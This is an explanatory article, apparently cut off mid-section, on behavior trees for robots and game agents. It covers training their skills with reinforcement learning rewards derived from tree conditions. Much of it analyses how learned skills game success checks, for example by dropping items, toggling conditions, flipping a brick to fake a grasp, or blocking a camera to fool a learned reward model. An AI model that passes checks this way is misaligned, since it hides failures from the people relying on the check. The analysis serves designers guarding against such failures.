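# Training behavior tree skills on their success conditions, and how learned skills game those conditions

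## Behavior trees, conditions and learned skills

A behavior tree is a program that decides which of several skills a robot or game character runs at each moment. It checks conditions many times a second, each time starting from the top of a tree of simple nodes. Video game programmers developed the technique in the 2000s for characters with many behaviors, and roboticists adopted it some years later. *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (Ögren and Sprague, 2022) explains the appeal by comparing behavior trees with finite state machines, the older way to organize such a program. In a state machine, each state contains the rules for jumping to other states, so N states can need on the order of N² jumps, and a programmer who removes a state has to revisit every jump to it. Each part of a behavior tree only has to return whether it succeeded.

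People can write the skills by hand or train them with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. A tree already contains a test of whether each skill has done its job, which makes that test an obvious candidate for the reward. However, the test covers only the requirements that someone thought to write down.

### How a tree runs

*Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017) gives the textbook account of how a behavior tree runs. Each pass of checking is called a tick. The root ticks its children, they tick theirs, and every node that receives a tick returns success, failure or running to its parent. The end nodes, called leaves, are either conditions or actions. A condition leaf tests whether something is true and returns only success or failure. An action leaf runs a skill and returns running while the skill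 is under way, success once it has finished and failure if it cannot finish. The designer chooses the tick rate, for example through the loop duration parameter in Nav2's *Behavior-Tree Navigator*, a robot navigation component.

Sequences and fallbacks are the inner nodes that control most of a behavior tree's execution. A sequence ticks its children from left to right, stops at the first one that returns failure or running, and returns that status to its parent. It returns success only if every child succeeds. A fallback treats its children as alternatives. It ticks them in the same order, but stops at the first one that returns success or running and returns that status. It returns failure only if every child fails.

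Colledanchise and Ögren illustrate the effect with a robot that has to find a ball, pick it up and carry it to a bin. While the robot is on its way to the bin, somebody takes the ball out of its hand and puts it on the floor. At the next tick the condition Ball Close fails, so the ticks no longer reach the skill Approach Bin, and the robot goes back to approaching the ball without needing a separate rule for this case.

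That recovery depends on the sequence rechecking the conditions to the left of the running skill at every tick, and many implementations skip the recheck. A node with memory tracks which children have finished and does not tick them again until the whole node has finished. The plain sequence node in BehaviorTree.CPP, a C++ library, works roughly this way. Once a child returns running, the node does not tick the previous children again (Faconti, 2025, *sequence_node.h File Reference*). The library has a separate reactive sequence for constant rechecking. In py_trees, a Python library, the programmer chooses with a memory setting on each sequence or fallback.

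Colledanchise and Ögren advise using nodes with memory only where nothing unexpected can undo a finished step, as on a production line where an arm picks, moves and places parts in a fixed workspace. A learned skill may itself undo an earlier step. If the sequence rechecks its conditions, the skill then loses control at the next tick, but under a node with memory it keeps control, and the damage can go undetected until the sequence ends. The trees below all recheck their conditions.

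### A warehouse robot

Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees*, built a simulated warehouse in which a small mobile robot with an arm collects and delivers items while a forklift drives around. Their tree is small enough to hold in the head, and it will serve as the running example. It has three learned skills, Move, Grasp and Place, and the conditions Safe (from the forklift), Have Item, At Goal and Item Placed, plus a helper condition, Near Item. Written out as text, with a question mark after each condition, it has roughly this form:

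```
Sequence
    Safe?
    Fallback
        Item Placed?
        Sequence:  Have Item?  At Goal?  Place
        Sequence:  Have Item?  Move (to the goal)
        Sequence:  Near Item?  Grasp
        Move (to the item)
```

The robot works from the bottom line to the top. It drives to the item, grasps it, drives to the goal and places it. The tree checks these stages in the opposite order, starting with the most advanced. Colledanchise and Ögren call this an implicit sequence, and it keeps the robot from repeating a stage it no longer needs. In their example, an agent that has already walked through a door should not go back to unlock it just because the door has since shut. If the item slips out of the gripper on the way to the goal, Have Item fails and control returns to Grasp. If Safe fails, the whole tree fails and an emergency stop follows.

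Move occurs twice, and Rietz and colleagues point out that the two occurrences have different requirements. There is nothing to drop on the way to the item.

### Success regions and operating regions

The theory of behavior trees describes all this with sets of states. A state x is a full description of the robot and its surroundings at one instant: joint angles, the position of the item, the speed of the forklift. For each node i, a function r(i) assigns to every state one of the three statuses. The success region of the node is the set of states in which it returns success,

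S(i) = { x : r(i) at x is success },

and the failure region F(i) and running region R(i) have matching definitions. Together the three cover every state without overlap. For a condition, R(i) is empty.

Sprague and Ögren (2023), in *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers*, explain success using the example of a subtree for opening a door. If the state lies in the subtree's success region, either the subtree has opened the door or the door was already open. The status is the same in both cases because it depends only on the current state, not on how that state came about. This hardly matters for a door, but it matters more for an item that the robot may have lowered gently or dropped.

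The operating region of a skill is the set of states in which the tree gives control to it. Ögren and Sprague define it in two steps. The influence region I(i) is the set of states in which ticks can reach node i at all:

- for the root, I(i) is the set of all states;
- a leftmost child has the same influence region as its parent;
- any other child of a sequence has the influence region of its left neighbor, cut down to the states where that neighbor succeeds;
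- any other child of a fallback has the influence region of its left neighbor, cut down to the states where that neighbor fails.

The operating region is then Ω(i) = I(i) ∩ R(i), the states in which ticks reach the node and the node returns running.

Applied to Place, the rules work as follows. Ticks get past the first child of the root only where Safe succeeds. They get past Item Placed only where it fails. Inside the next sequence they need Have Item and then At Goal to succeed. Assume, to keep things simple, that the skills themselves only ever return running and leave the verdict to the conditions. Then

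Ω(Place) = S(Safe) ∩ F(Item Placed) ∩ S(Have Item) ∩ S(At Goal).

The same steps give the rest of the tree. These entries are worked out here from the general rules and the listing above, under that simplifying assumption.

| Skill | Operating region |
|---|---|
| Move (to the item) | Safe, not Item Placed, not Have Item, not Near Item |
| Grasp | Safe, not Item Placed, not Have Item, Near Item |
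| Move (to the goal) | Safe, not Item Placed, Have Item, not At Goal |
| Place | Safe, not Item Placed, Have Item, At Goal |

No two rows overlap, and Ögren and Sprague prove the general result that exactly one leaf is in control whenever the tree is running. The success region of the whole tree is S(Safe) ∩ S(Item Placed). This formalism does not cover nodes with memory, because their status depends on earlier events as well as on x.

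### Preconditions, postconditions and backward chaining

A precondition must be true before a skill may start. For Place, the preconditions are Have Item and At Goal. A postcondition is the tree's check for what the skill is meant to make true. For Place, it is Item Placed.

Colledanchise and Ögren advise against leaving a skill's postcondition inside its code, as some trees do. If a tree calls Unlock Door when the door is already unlocked, the skill might return success at once, or it might try to turn the key further and fail, and a reader can't tell which from the tree. They recommend putting the condition beside the skill as a separate leaf under a fallback, so that the skill runs only when the condition fails.

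Given a list of skills with their preconditions and postconditions, a designer can build a whole tree backward from the goals. Kartašev, Salér and Ögren (2021), in *Improving the Performance of Backward Chained Behavior Trees that use Reinforcement Learning*, do so for an agent in the video game Minecraft. Their list includes these skills:

| Skill | Postcondition | Preconditions |
|---|---|---|
| Eat | Not hungry | Has food |
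| Kill cow | Has food | Close to cow, Has sword |
| Pick apple | Has food | Close to apple |
| Chase cow | Close to cow | Can see cow |
| Search for cow | Can see cow | none |
| Craft sword | Has sword | Has materials, Has crafting table |
| Defeat hostile | Safe from hostiles | none |
| Escape from fire | Safe from fire | none |

The designer starts with a sequence of top-level goals: Safe from fire, Safe from hostiles, Not hungry. The designer then replaces each condition with a subtree that achieves it, a fallback that checks the condition and, if it is false, moves to a sequence that checks the skill's preconditions and then runs the skill. Not hungry becomes "Not hungry, or else Has food and then Eat". This adds the condition Has food, which the designer replaces with "Has food, or else Has sword, Close to cow and then Kill cow", with the apple as an alternative branch. Close to cow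 becomes "Close to cow, or else Can see cow and then Chase cow". The process stops when no skill on the list can achieve any of the remaining preconditions.

Now consider what has to hold for this tree to keep running Chase cow. Going through the conditions that a tick meets on its way down to that leaf:

- Safe from fire and Safe from hostiles stand earlier in the top sequence, so both must succeed.
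- Not hungry, Has food and Close to cow each stand first in a fallback, so all of them must fail. Otherwise there would be no reason to chase a cow.
- Has sword stands before Close to cow in the sequence that ends in Kill cow, so it must succeed.
- Can see cow must succeed too, but it is the skill's own precondition.

Kartašev and colleagues define a skill's active constraint conditions, or ACCs, as the conditions, other than the skill's own preconditions, that must stay true for the tree to keep running that skill. Chase cow has three ACCs: Safe from fire, Safe from hostiles and Has sword. The idea of ACCs comes from an earlier proof by Ögren about when backward-chained trees reach their goals.

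A skill's ACCs depend on where it sits in the tree. The table lists Close to cow before Has sword, and a tree that checked them in that order would send the agent after the cow unarmed. Has sword would then not be an ACC of Chase cow, and Close to cow would become an ACC of Craft sword. A skill's ACCs also don't necessarily include everything the agent has achieved. The agent needed materials and a crafting table to make the sword, but once it has the sword, it can lose both without affecting the chase.

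When a skill breaks one of its ACCs, the behavior tree switches to the skill that repairs the condition. Kartašev and colleagues describe how this switching can repeat forever. In their example, a fire burns between the agent and the cow. Chase cow takes the agent too close to the fire, Escape from fire takes it away, and Chase cow resumes.

### The reinforcement learning that is needed

In reinforcement learning, a program receives the state at each time step, or in practice some sensor readings, and picks an action. In a behavior tree an "action" is a whole skill, but here it means a single low-level command. In the warehouse simulation, the readings are 37 numbers, and an action is one of 6,250 combinations of commands to the wheels, the arm and the suction cup. After each action, the program receives a number called the reward. The rule that selects actions from states is the policy,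 and a learned leaf is a leaf whose skill is a policy trained this way. Training consists of many episodes, each of which runs from some starting state until the task is complete, time runs out or some other event ends it.

The training algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

of the rewards in an episode. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less whenever it is below 1. A value function gives the return to expect from a given state, or from taking action a in state x, usually written q(x, a). A finished skill can then simply choose, in every state, the action with the highest q.

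Discounting penalizes careful work when it takes more steps. In an invented example, the only reward is a single 1 on success, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A policy that succeeds after 20 steps has a return of 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, and one that succeeds after 60 steps has a return of about 0.55. If the slower policy uses the extra 40 steps to set an item down softly, its return is about a third lower and it receives no reward for the softness.

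### What Place is for

Suppose the designer of the warehouse robot trains Place with exactly that reward, a 1 when Item Placed becomes true. (Rietz and colleagues used a different reward, for bringing the box closer to the placing position.) Something has to decide whether Item Placed holds, and this piece of code, or in some systems a trained model, is the checker. For illustration, let it compare two positions and return success if the center of the item is within 10 cm of the target. Then

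S(Item Placed) = { x : the distance from item to target is at most 10 cm }.

The designer wants more than this. The item should arrive undamaged and upright, and it should stay in place after the robot drives off, so a box hanging half over the edge of a shelf is not acceptable. The robot also should not push a neighboring box onto the floor to make room. The tree includes none of these parts of the intended outcome. Nobody thought to mention some of them, and others are hard to sense. For example, a position check can't distinguish a cracked jar from an intact one.

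A shortcut is behavior that makes the checked condition true, or otherwise collects the reward, while missing the intended outcome. Rietz and colleagues suggest that Place might learn to drop the item from an unsafe height, though they did not measure this. A policy starts with no bias against dropping items, and under this reward a dropped item within 10 cm of the target receives as much as one set down with care, or more if it gets there sooner. The tree would not detect the drop, because it checks only the condition.

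## Turning a node's conditions into a reward

To train a leaf by reinforcement learning, a designer has to decide where episodes start, what to reward, what to penalize and what ends an episode. The tree's conditions can settle most of this, but the designer does not have to use them. In *A Framework for Constrained and Adaptive Behavior-Based Agents*, Pereira and Engel (2015) proposed the learning action node, a leaf that contains its own reinforcement learning problem. The designer chooses the state description, the available actions and the reward. For a leaf that grabs objects, they suggest using the object's position relative to the hand as the state and the arm's joint configurations as the actions. The reward is positive if the robot grabs the object and negative if it does not.

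They tested the idea on a simulated firefighter who moves from room to room with three extinguishers, each of which works on only one type of fire. The learned leaf received +10 for putting a fire out and −10 for using the wrong extinguisher. In a second version, fires had an intensity from 1 to 3 that dropped by one at each tick, and the leaf received 10 divided by the current intensity for every tick with the right extinguisher. This gives more total reward for fires that start larger. A fire that starts at intensity 3 yields 10/3 + 10/2 + 10, or about 18.3, while one that starts at intensity 1 yields only 10 (this calculation is not in the paper). The difference did no harm because the firefighter could not make a fire grow. If it could have, it would have had a reason to let small fires become large.

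With a learning action node, the designer can also reward one thing while the tree checks another, and nothing in training or in the tree will reveal the mismatch. Deriving the reward from the condition prevents this, but the policy can still exploit whatever the condition omits.

### The three-constant reward

Kartašev and colleagues derive the reward from the conditions of a backward-chained tree. For a step that ends in state x′, the skill receives one of three constants:

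```
M_p      if x′ satisfies the skill's postcondition
M_ACC    if x′ breaks at least one of the skill's ACCs
M_t      otherwise
```

M_p is a large prize. The other two are negative, and M_ACC is the worse of them. In the Minecraft experiments M_p was 1000 and M_t, the charge for time, was −0.1. An episode ended when the postcondition became true, when the agent died or when it reached a step limit. The experiments compared four ways of handling a broken ACC:

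| Setting | M_ACC | Does a broken ACC end the episode? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | No |
| Charge only | −10 | No |
| End only | 0 | Yes |
| Charge and end | −1000 | Yes |

All three settings that accounted for the ACCs reduced violations. The penalty of 10 applies at every step on which an ACC is broken, and Kartašev and colleagues warn that a much larger repeated penalty could make training unstable. The penalty of 1000 avoids that problem because the episode ends as soon as the agent incurs it.

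In the warehouse tree, Place would earn the prize when Item Placed becomes true, and its only ACC is Safe. If the designer's code checks the three cases from top to bottom, a step that satisfies the postcondition and breaks an ACC at the same time earns the full prize, so Place would receive no penalty for completing the delivery in the forklift's path.

### Where episodes start and end

A skill only needs to learn about the states in its operating region, because it runs only there. Some of these states are much more common than others, and the simplest way to sample the common ones is to run the rest of the tree until it gives control to the skill. Kartašev and colleagues do this in the settings where a broken ACC ends the episode. They let the other skills repair the condition, for instance by taking the agent out of the fire, and then start a new episode without resetting the simulation.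 The resulting episodes resemble the situations the skill will meet in use.

For Place, this would mean starting with the item as Grasp picked it up and Move carried it, perhaps tilted or off-center. A designer who instead resets the simulation to one tidy pose trains Place on a grip it may rarely encounter.

Training should likewise end an episode when an ACC breaks, because a broken ACC takes control away from the skill in the finished tree. The same reasoning applies to preconditions, which the definition does not mention. Suppose Place drops the item half a meter from the target. In the tree, Have Item fails and Grasp takes over. Under the definition as written, the training episode continues, because Have Item is a precondition of Place and not one of its ACCs. Place could then learn to shove the item along the shelf until it is within 10 cm of the target, which it could never do in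 the tree. Ending the episode whenever the state leaves the operating region avoids this mismatch.

Events after an episode ends don't affect its return. If the item slides off the shelf a second after Item Placed becomes true, Place is still rewarded for success. One remedy is to replace this fixed success reward with a value function that estimates how well the next skill can continue from the final state.

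### What the numbers reward

The constants determine how much speed, reliability and safety count relative to one another, and a designer can calculate these trade-offs before training. The calculations in this part are not from the papers unless a source is named.

Without discounting, 200 extra steps add 200 × 0.1 = 20 to the time penalty, which is 2% of the reward for success. A policy that takes 200 steps longer therefore has the same expected return as a faster one if it succeeds 2 percentage points more often. This preference for reliability seems sensible.

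Discounting makes an early success worth much more than a late one. Kartašev and colleagues trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and kept the default parameters of their software library, Stable-Baselines3. The library's documentation gives 0.99 as PPO's default discount factor, so the experiments almost certainly used it. At 0.99, a success reward of 1000 at step 200 is worth 1000 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 134, at the start of the episode. At step 400 it is worth about 18. The earlier success is therefore worth about 7.5 times as much, and a policy that reaches the cow at step 200 on one attempt in five earns more on average than a policy that always reaches it at step 400. The time penalty has little effect on this comparison, because the discounted penalties add up to at most 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, however long the episode lasts.

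The same discount weakens the penalty of 10 for violating an ACC. When the reward of 1000 is close, each step of delay reduces its value by about 1%, or 10, which is as much as the penalty. In the setting that uses only the penalty, the agent therefore gains by taking one step through the fire if this saves two steps on the way to the cow and the cow is within about 70 steps. This may partly explain why the penalty alone prevented fewer violations than ending the episode did.

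Ending the episode can backfire too. Kartašev and colleagues argue that an early end is always bad for the agent because it puts the prize out of reach. However, it also stops the time charges. A policy that is certain to succeed after T steps has a return of

1000 × 0.99ᵀ − 10 × (1 − 0.99ᵀ) = 1010 × 0.99ᵀ − 10,

which drops below zero at T = 460. In the end-only setting, breaking an ACC at once gives a return of zero. If success is at least 460 steps away, the best policy under this reward is therefore to walk into the fire. Death, which also ends the episode, has nearly the same effect if it does not break an ACC. Kartašev and colleagues report no such behavior, and their training converged to policies with consistently good rewards. The charge of 1000 in the last setting also rules it out.

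A small experiment provides evidence of this kind of failure. In *Designing Behavior Trees from Goal-Oriented LTLf Formulas*, Neupane, Mercer and Goodrich (2023) used a behavior tree to control a mouse on a grid of 16 cells. The mouse had to fetch cheese and bring it home without entering a cell that was on fire, and its moves sometimes slipped sideways. They computed its policies by policy iteration, which works out the best policy from a known model of the world instead of learning by trial and error. The penalty for each ordinary step ranged from 0.04 to 1.5. With large penalties, missions were shorter and succeeded less often, because the mouse ended up in the fire.

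### Paying while a condition holds, each time it becomes true, or once

So far, the reward for success has come once, at the end of an episode. A designer who trains one policy on a longer task, such as a whole delivery, may also want to reward intermediate conditions like Have Item, and then has to decide how often to give those rewards.

If the reward is 1 for every step on which the condition holds, a policy that keeps it true forever gets a return of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at a discount factor of 0.99. This reward favors maintaining the condition, but it may also favor never finishing the task. For example, if the condition is that the robot has an item in its gripper, and delivering the item ends the episode, the reward for delivery has to exceed 100, or the robot does better by standing still and holding it.

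Paying only when the condition becomes true removes the reward for waiting but creates an incentive to toggle it. Let each rise from false to true pay 1, let each fall back to false cost c, and let k steps pass between one change and the next. Starting from the first rise, a policy that toggles the condition forever has a return V that satisfies

V = 1 − cγᵏ + γ²ᵏV, so V = (1 − cγᵏ) / (1 − γ²ᵏ).

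A policy that makes the condition true and leaves it alone has a return of 1. Toggling is better when 1 − cγᵏ exceeds 1 − γ²ᵏ, which simplifies to c < γᵏ. With γ = 0.99 and k = 5, the threshold is about 0.951:

| Charge c for each fall | Return from toggling | Return from staying true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Even if the penalty for losing the condition is 90% of the reward for achieving it, toggling still earns about 50% more than leaving the condition true. A penalty equal to the reward is always enough to remove the incentive to toggle when γ is below 1. If the condition stays true and false for different lengths of time, the k in the threshold is the time needed to make it true again, so the conditions that are quickest to restore need the largest penalties. Have Item is one of these for a robot that can put an item down and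 pick it up again within a few steps.

Rewarding each subtask only once per episode also prevents toggling, but it gives the policy no incentive to repeat a step that has been undone. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated task in which a gripper moves a block to one of two targets. Success was near zero when the policy received each subtask's reward only once. It rose above 60% when the policy received a reward every time it completed a subtask and a penalty every time a completed subtask was undone.

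If the episode ends at the first success, the three schemes have the same effect. The condition can become true only once, so a leaf trained with the three-constant reward cannot get extra reward by toggling its postcondition.

### Rewarding progress

A reward given only for success can be too rare to learn from. A policy that begins with random movements may never place an item, so it would never receive the reward. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for progress, as Rietz and colleagues did for Place.

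Progress rewards can go wrong in the same way as rewards for intermediate conditions. If Place earns something for every centimeter toward the target and loses nothing for moving away, it can collect reward indefinitely by moving the item back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs of this kind to one cause and gave a general way to avoid them. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for every state that is higher for more promising states, and adds to the reward for each step from x to x′ the amount

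γΦ(x′) − Φ(x).

This method is called potential-based shaping. Over an episode of N steps, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once with the same discount, so the total extra reward is γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(first state). If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, this total depends only on where the episode started, so the extra reward guides the policy during learning but cannot change which policy is best.

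For example, let Φ be minus the distance from the item to the target in meters, with γ = 0.99. Moving the item from 1.0 m to 0.9 m gives a reward of 0.99 × (−0.9) + 1.0 = 0.109. Moving it back on the next step gives −0.09. The discounted total is 0.109 − 0.99 × 0.09 = 0.0199, the same as for holding the item still at 1.0 m for two steps.

Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the task, no other form of added reward for transitions between states has this guarantee. Any other form may make a policy that is worse under the original reward the best one under the new reward.

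The guarantee holds even when the original reward is faulty. If the reward for Item Placed makes dropping the item the best policy, dropping remains the best policy after shaping. Shaping may even make dropping easier to learn, since the item gets closer to the target as it falls.

The tree's own structure can also supply the potential. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, 2026) uses temporal behavior trees, which have sequences and fallbacks, but they describe a task and score recorded runs rather than select skills. The score, called robustness, is positive if the run satisfies the description, and its size is the margin by which the run satisfies or violates it. For the condition "within 10 cm of the target", an item 4 cm away would score +6 and an item 25 cm away would score −15.

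At each step their reward is the discounted increase in robustness of the run so far, multiplied by a constant. The sum cancels as before, but here they do not set the final potential to zero. The final robustness remains in the return and acts as the prize. Two additions deal with cases in which the increase contains no useful information:

- Once a run has entered a forbidden zone, nothing later can repair its robustness. The increase is then zero at every step, whether or not the agent leaves the zone. A separate safety charge therefore applies at each step inside the zone, in proportion to the size of the violation.
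- A parallel node, which requires several things at once, takes its score from the weakest child that it needs. Improving any other child has no effect on that score. A second potential therefore rewards progress on every child, and its final value is zero so that it doesn't alter the goal.

Krsmanović and Finkbeiner trained a single policy for each task, in a small grid world and a continuous two-dimensional world, with 20 training runs per method. They also used a curriculum, training the policy on parts of the tree before the whole tree. The table shows the share of test episodes that satisfied the full description.

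| Task | Prize on completion only | Robustness reward, no curriculum | Robustness reward with curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: reach red, then blue | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grid: repeated patrol | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Grid: reach a goal, avoid obstacles | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Continuous: reach a goal, avoid hazards | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.64 |

The denser reward accounts for the gains on the first two tasks, and the curriculum for the gain on the last. These rates measure agreement with the written description, which is also the source of the reward, so they don't test whether a policy exploited something the description left out.

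Robustness also gives a higher reward for succeeding by a wider margin. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner point out that a policy that usually succeeds by a wide margin can therefore score higher than one that always succeeds by a narrow margin, when outcomes are partly random. In a hypothetical case, a policy that succeeds 80% of the time with a margin of 1, and otherwise scores just below zero, averages about 0.8, while a policy that always succeeds with a margin of 0.5 averages 0.5. A designer who cares only whether the item is on the shelf would choose the second policy.

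Schmeil, Waxenegger-Wilfing and Schirmer (2026), in *A Reward-Petri-Net Interpretation of Temporal Behavior Trees*, convert the same type of tree into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place as a process advances. They found that rewards based on these trees made learning possible on tasks where ordinary reinforcement learning failed. They also controlled how learning progressed by varying how they distributed the reward over the tree.

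### Using the tree's status as the reward

The status a tree returns at each tick can serve as the reward. Pereira and Engel mention this option for a learned inner node that chooses among its children. The node would receive a positive reward when a child returns success and a negative one when the child returns failure.

Neupane and colleagues built a full training method on this idea. They start with a goal written in finite-trace linear temporal logic (LTLf), a formal language for statements about finite runs, such as "eventually A" or "A until B". An algorithm translates the goal into a behavior tree whose tasks each have the same layout as in a backward-chained tree. Global constraints such as "not in the fire" must hold throughout. They prove that every run on which the tree returns success satisfies the original formula.

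For the mouse, each action leaf has a table with a probability for every move in every cell, and all moves start out equally likely. After an episode of m steps, the method adjusts the probability of the move made at step t by

0.9^(m − t) × b,

where b is +1 if the tree returned success and −1 if it returned failure, and then rescales the probabilities in each cell so that they add up to 1. The last move gets the full adjustment, while a move ten steps earlier gets about a third of it. The leaf that looks for cheese learns from the status of its own subtree, as does the leaf that goes home, so a mouse that finds the cheese and then burns on the way back still gets credit for finding it.

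Each policy trained for 200 episodes of at most 50 steps from one starting cell and was tested from random starting cells. The policies succeeded more often in the tests than during training. They also succeeded more often than policy iteration when the hand-set rewards fitted the goal poorly, but this doesn't show that status feedback is better than well-chosen rewards. The proof rules out successful runs that violate the formula, but the formula covers only the cheese, the home cell and the fire.

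A reward behavior tree gives rewards for changes of status inside the tree as well as for the final result. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) use one to train simulated attackers, then retrain a computer network's defense software against them. The tree tracks the progress of the attack and calculates the reward, but it does not choose the attacker's actions. Each leaf is a small state machine that gives one reward when its status changes and another for each step it remains in success. A sequence at the root orders the stages, in which the attacker floods at least three machines with traffic, moves from the user machines to the company's servers, moves on to the operational server, and keeps disrupting the service there.

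They compared this reward with the simulation's original one, which mainly rewards compromising machines and disrupting the operational server. They measured the share of time steps on which the attacker disrupted that server, averaged over 1,000 episodes, using the best of four trained policies. With all the new attack actions available, switching from the original reward to this one raised the share from 0.24 to 0.73 against one strong defender and from 0.15 to 0.60 against another. With only the original actions, the share against the second defender was zero under either reward.

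Rewarding each step spent in success suits this task because the attacker's goal is to keep the service down, and the reward at the last leaf closely matches the measure of success. The fit is less clear in the flooding stage, where the leaves give a reward when the attacker starts flooding a machine, and the attacker can stop and start again. Whether doing so increases the total reward depends on the penalty for stopping and the time needed to restart, as in the toggling calculation. Potteiger and colleagues do not report such cycling.

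## How a skill can pass the check and miss the purpose

All of these rewards rely on a checker, and the checker's verdict covers only part of what the designer wants. The gap is easy to write down. A trajectory is the full series of states and actions in one episode. For the warehouse robot's Place skill, two sets of trajectories matter:

```
Accepted = trajectories whose final state lies in S(Item Placed)
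Wanted   = trajectories that give the designer the intended outcome
```

A trajectory in Accepted but outside Wanted is a shortcut. A trajectory can also be in Wanted but outside Accepted, for instance when Place sets a box down neatly 11 cm from the target and receives no reward. This wastes training time, but the designer is likely to notice it because the success rate stays low.

Robot learning without behavior trees uses the same kind of check. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026), which trains robots to follow instructions in ordinary language, gives a reward of 1 to any trajectory that completes the task, such as opening a drawer, and 0 to every other. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) uses a hand-written success rule for each task, which avoids the work of designing a more detailed reward. In *RL Token* (2026), a human supervisor labels each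 episode a success or a failure when it ends. Most of the cases below come from this field because few people have looked for shortcuts in learned leaves.

Suppose Place is trained on such a reward and has two ways of delivering a jar. It can lower the jar slowly, which works in only 60% of attempts because the arm sometimes jams against the shelf. Or it can drop the jar from above, which lands it within 10 cm of the target in 90% of attempts but cracks it in half of those.

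| Share of attempts that use the drop | Item Placed becomes true | Jar placed and intact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| Half | 75% | 52.5% |
| All | 90% | 45% |

The reward depends only on the middle column, so training shifts the policy toward the lower rows of the table. The designer sees the success rate rise from 60% to 90%, while the share of usable deliveries falls by a quarter.

### Declared and actual effects

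*CABTO* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a notation that makes the mismatch more specific. The paper studies how to build the skills and conditions for a behavior tree automatically. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, assembles the skills from existing robot software. They are therefore not learned leaves in the sense used here, but the notation fits learned leaves equally well.

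It treats the state of the world as the set of conditions that are currently true. Each action has a declared description and an actual policy, and both have three lists: the preconditions, the conditions that the action makes true (the add list) and the conditions that it makes false (the delete list). An action that starts in state s ends in

s′ = (s ∪ add) \ del,

that is, s with the added conditions put in and the deleted ones taken out. For Place, the declared add list is Item Placed and the declared delete list is Have Item. The table compares this with four invented outcomes, in a version of the warehouse that also has a condition called Neighbor On Shelf.

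| Outcome | Actual add list | Actual delete list | Difference from the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place sets the item down at the target | Item Placed | Have Item | None |
| The item falls on the floor | Empty | Have Item | A missing addition |
| The item reaches the target, but a neighboring box falls off | Item Placed | Have Item, Neighbor On Shelf | An extra deletion |
| The jar reaches the target cracked | Item Placed | Have Item | None |

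The skill loses its reward when an addition is missing, so training discourages this, and the tree detects it at the next tick. Nothing penalizes or detects the extra deletion unless another part of the reward or the tree tests Neighbor On Shelf. The cracked jar does not show up as a difference at all, because no condition describes cracks. The lists can contain only conditions that someone has defined, and there are usually few of these. Cai and colleagues' seven sets of robot tasks needed 5.5 kinds of condition on average.

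Cai and colleagues call an action consistent if its actual add and delete lists equal the declared ones and it needs no preconditions beyond the declared ones. This is the right standard, but the test in their search procedure is weaker. It runs the policy from a sampled starting state and accepts it if the final state contains everything in (pre ∪ add) \ del. This test would reject a policy that fails to make a declared condition true or that destroys a precondition it should have preserved. But it would accept a policy that knocks the neighboring box off the shelf, since Neighbor On Shelf is on none of the declared lists, or one that leaves a condition true when it should have made it false. These are inferences from the formula, and the paper reports no such failures.

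Deletions may also be harder to declare correctly. Cai and colleagues tested whether a vision-language model could repair faulty skill descriptions after watching the skill run. One description, for putting an object somewhere, did not delete the object's old location, so it implied that the object was in two places at once. The model repaired this fault in 40% of ten trials, compared with 70% to 90% for four faults in preconditions or add lists. They attribute the low rate to the fault having no visible counterpart. The comparison included only one faulty delete list, so it is weak evidence about delete lists in general.

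### Conditions that measure a stand-in

Many things a designer cares about are hard to sense directly, so the checker measures something that usually occurs with them. A skill can then pass the check without doing what the designer wanted. The two best-known cases of this in robot learning date from 2017.

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm with three fingers to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Rewarding only the finished stack led to no learning, so they added smaller rewards for earlier stages, including 0.25 for a grasp. The grasp check tested whether the brick was at least 3 cm above the table and did not examine the fingers. The paper's list of rewards describes that height as "only possible if the arm is holding the brick".

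During the design of these rewards, the arm learned to flip the brick because the code calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on it. The designers expected that point to rise when the fingers gripped and lifted the brick, but the arm found a way to raise it without a grasp. If the point was near the underside, for example, turning the brick over would do this. In a behavior tree, a Have Item condition with this fault would succeed for a flipped brick, and on the next tick the robot would start driving to the goal with an empty gripper.

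The other case involved a learned checker. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method, developed with DeepMind, in which a person repeatedly watches two short video clips of a robot and picks the one closer to the goal. A model learns to predict these choices, and its output becomes the reward. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it. The people judging the clips could not see depth, so the model learned to reward something closer to the appearance of a grasp from that camera than to an actual grasp. OpenAI solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth.

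A designer can see a wrong reference point in the code, but can't see that a learned checker depends on the camera's angle, because nobody wrote the angle down as part of the condition and the checker's program contains only numbers. However, a person looking at the robot from the side can spot the fake grasp at once, while a small error in a height calculation may go unnoticed until a policy exploits it.

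### Conditions that cover only the end state

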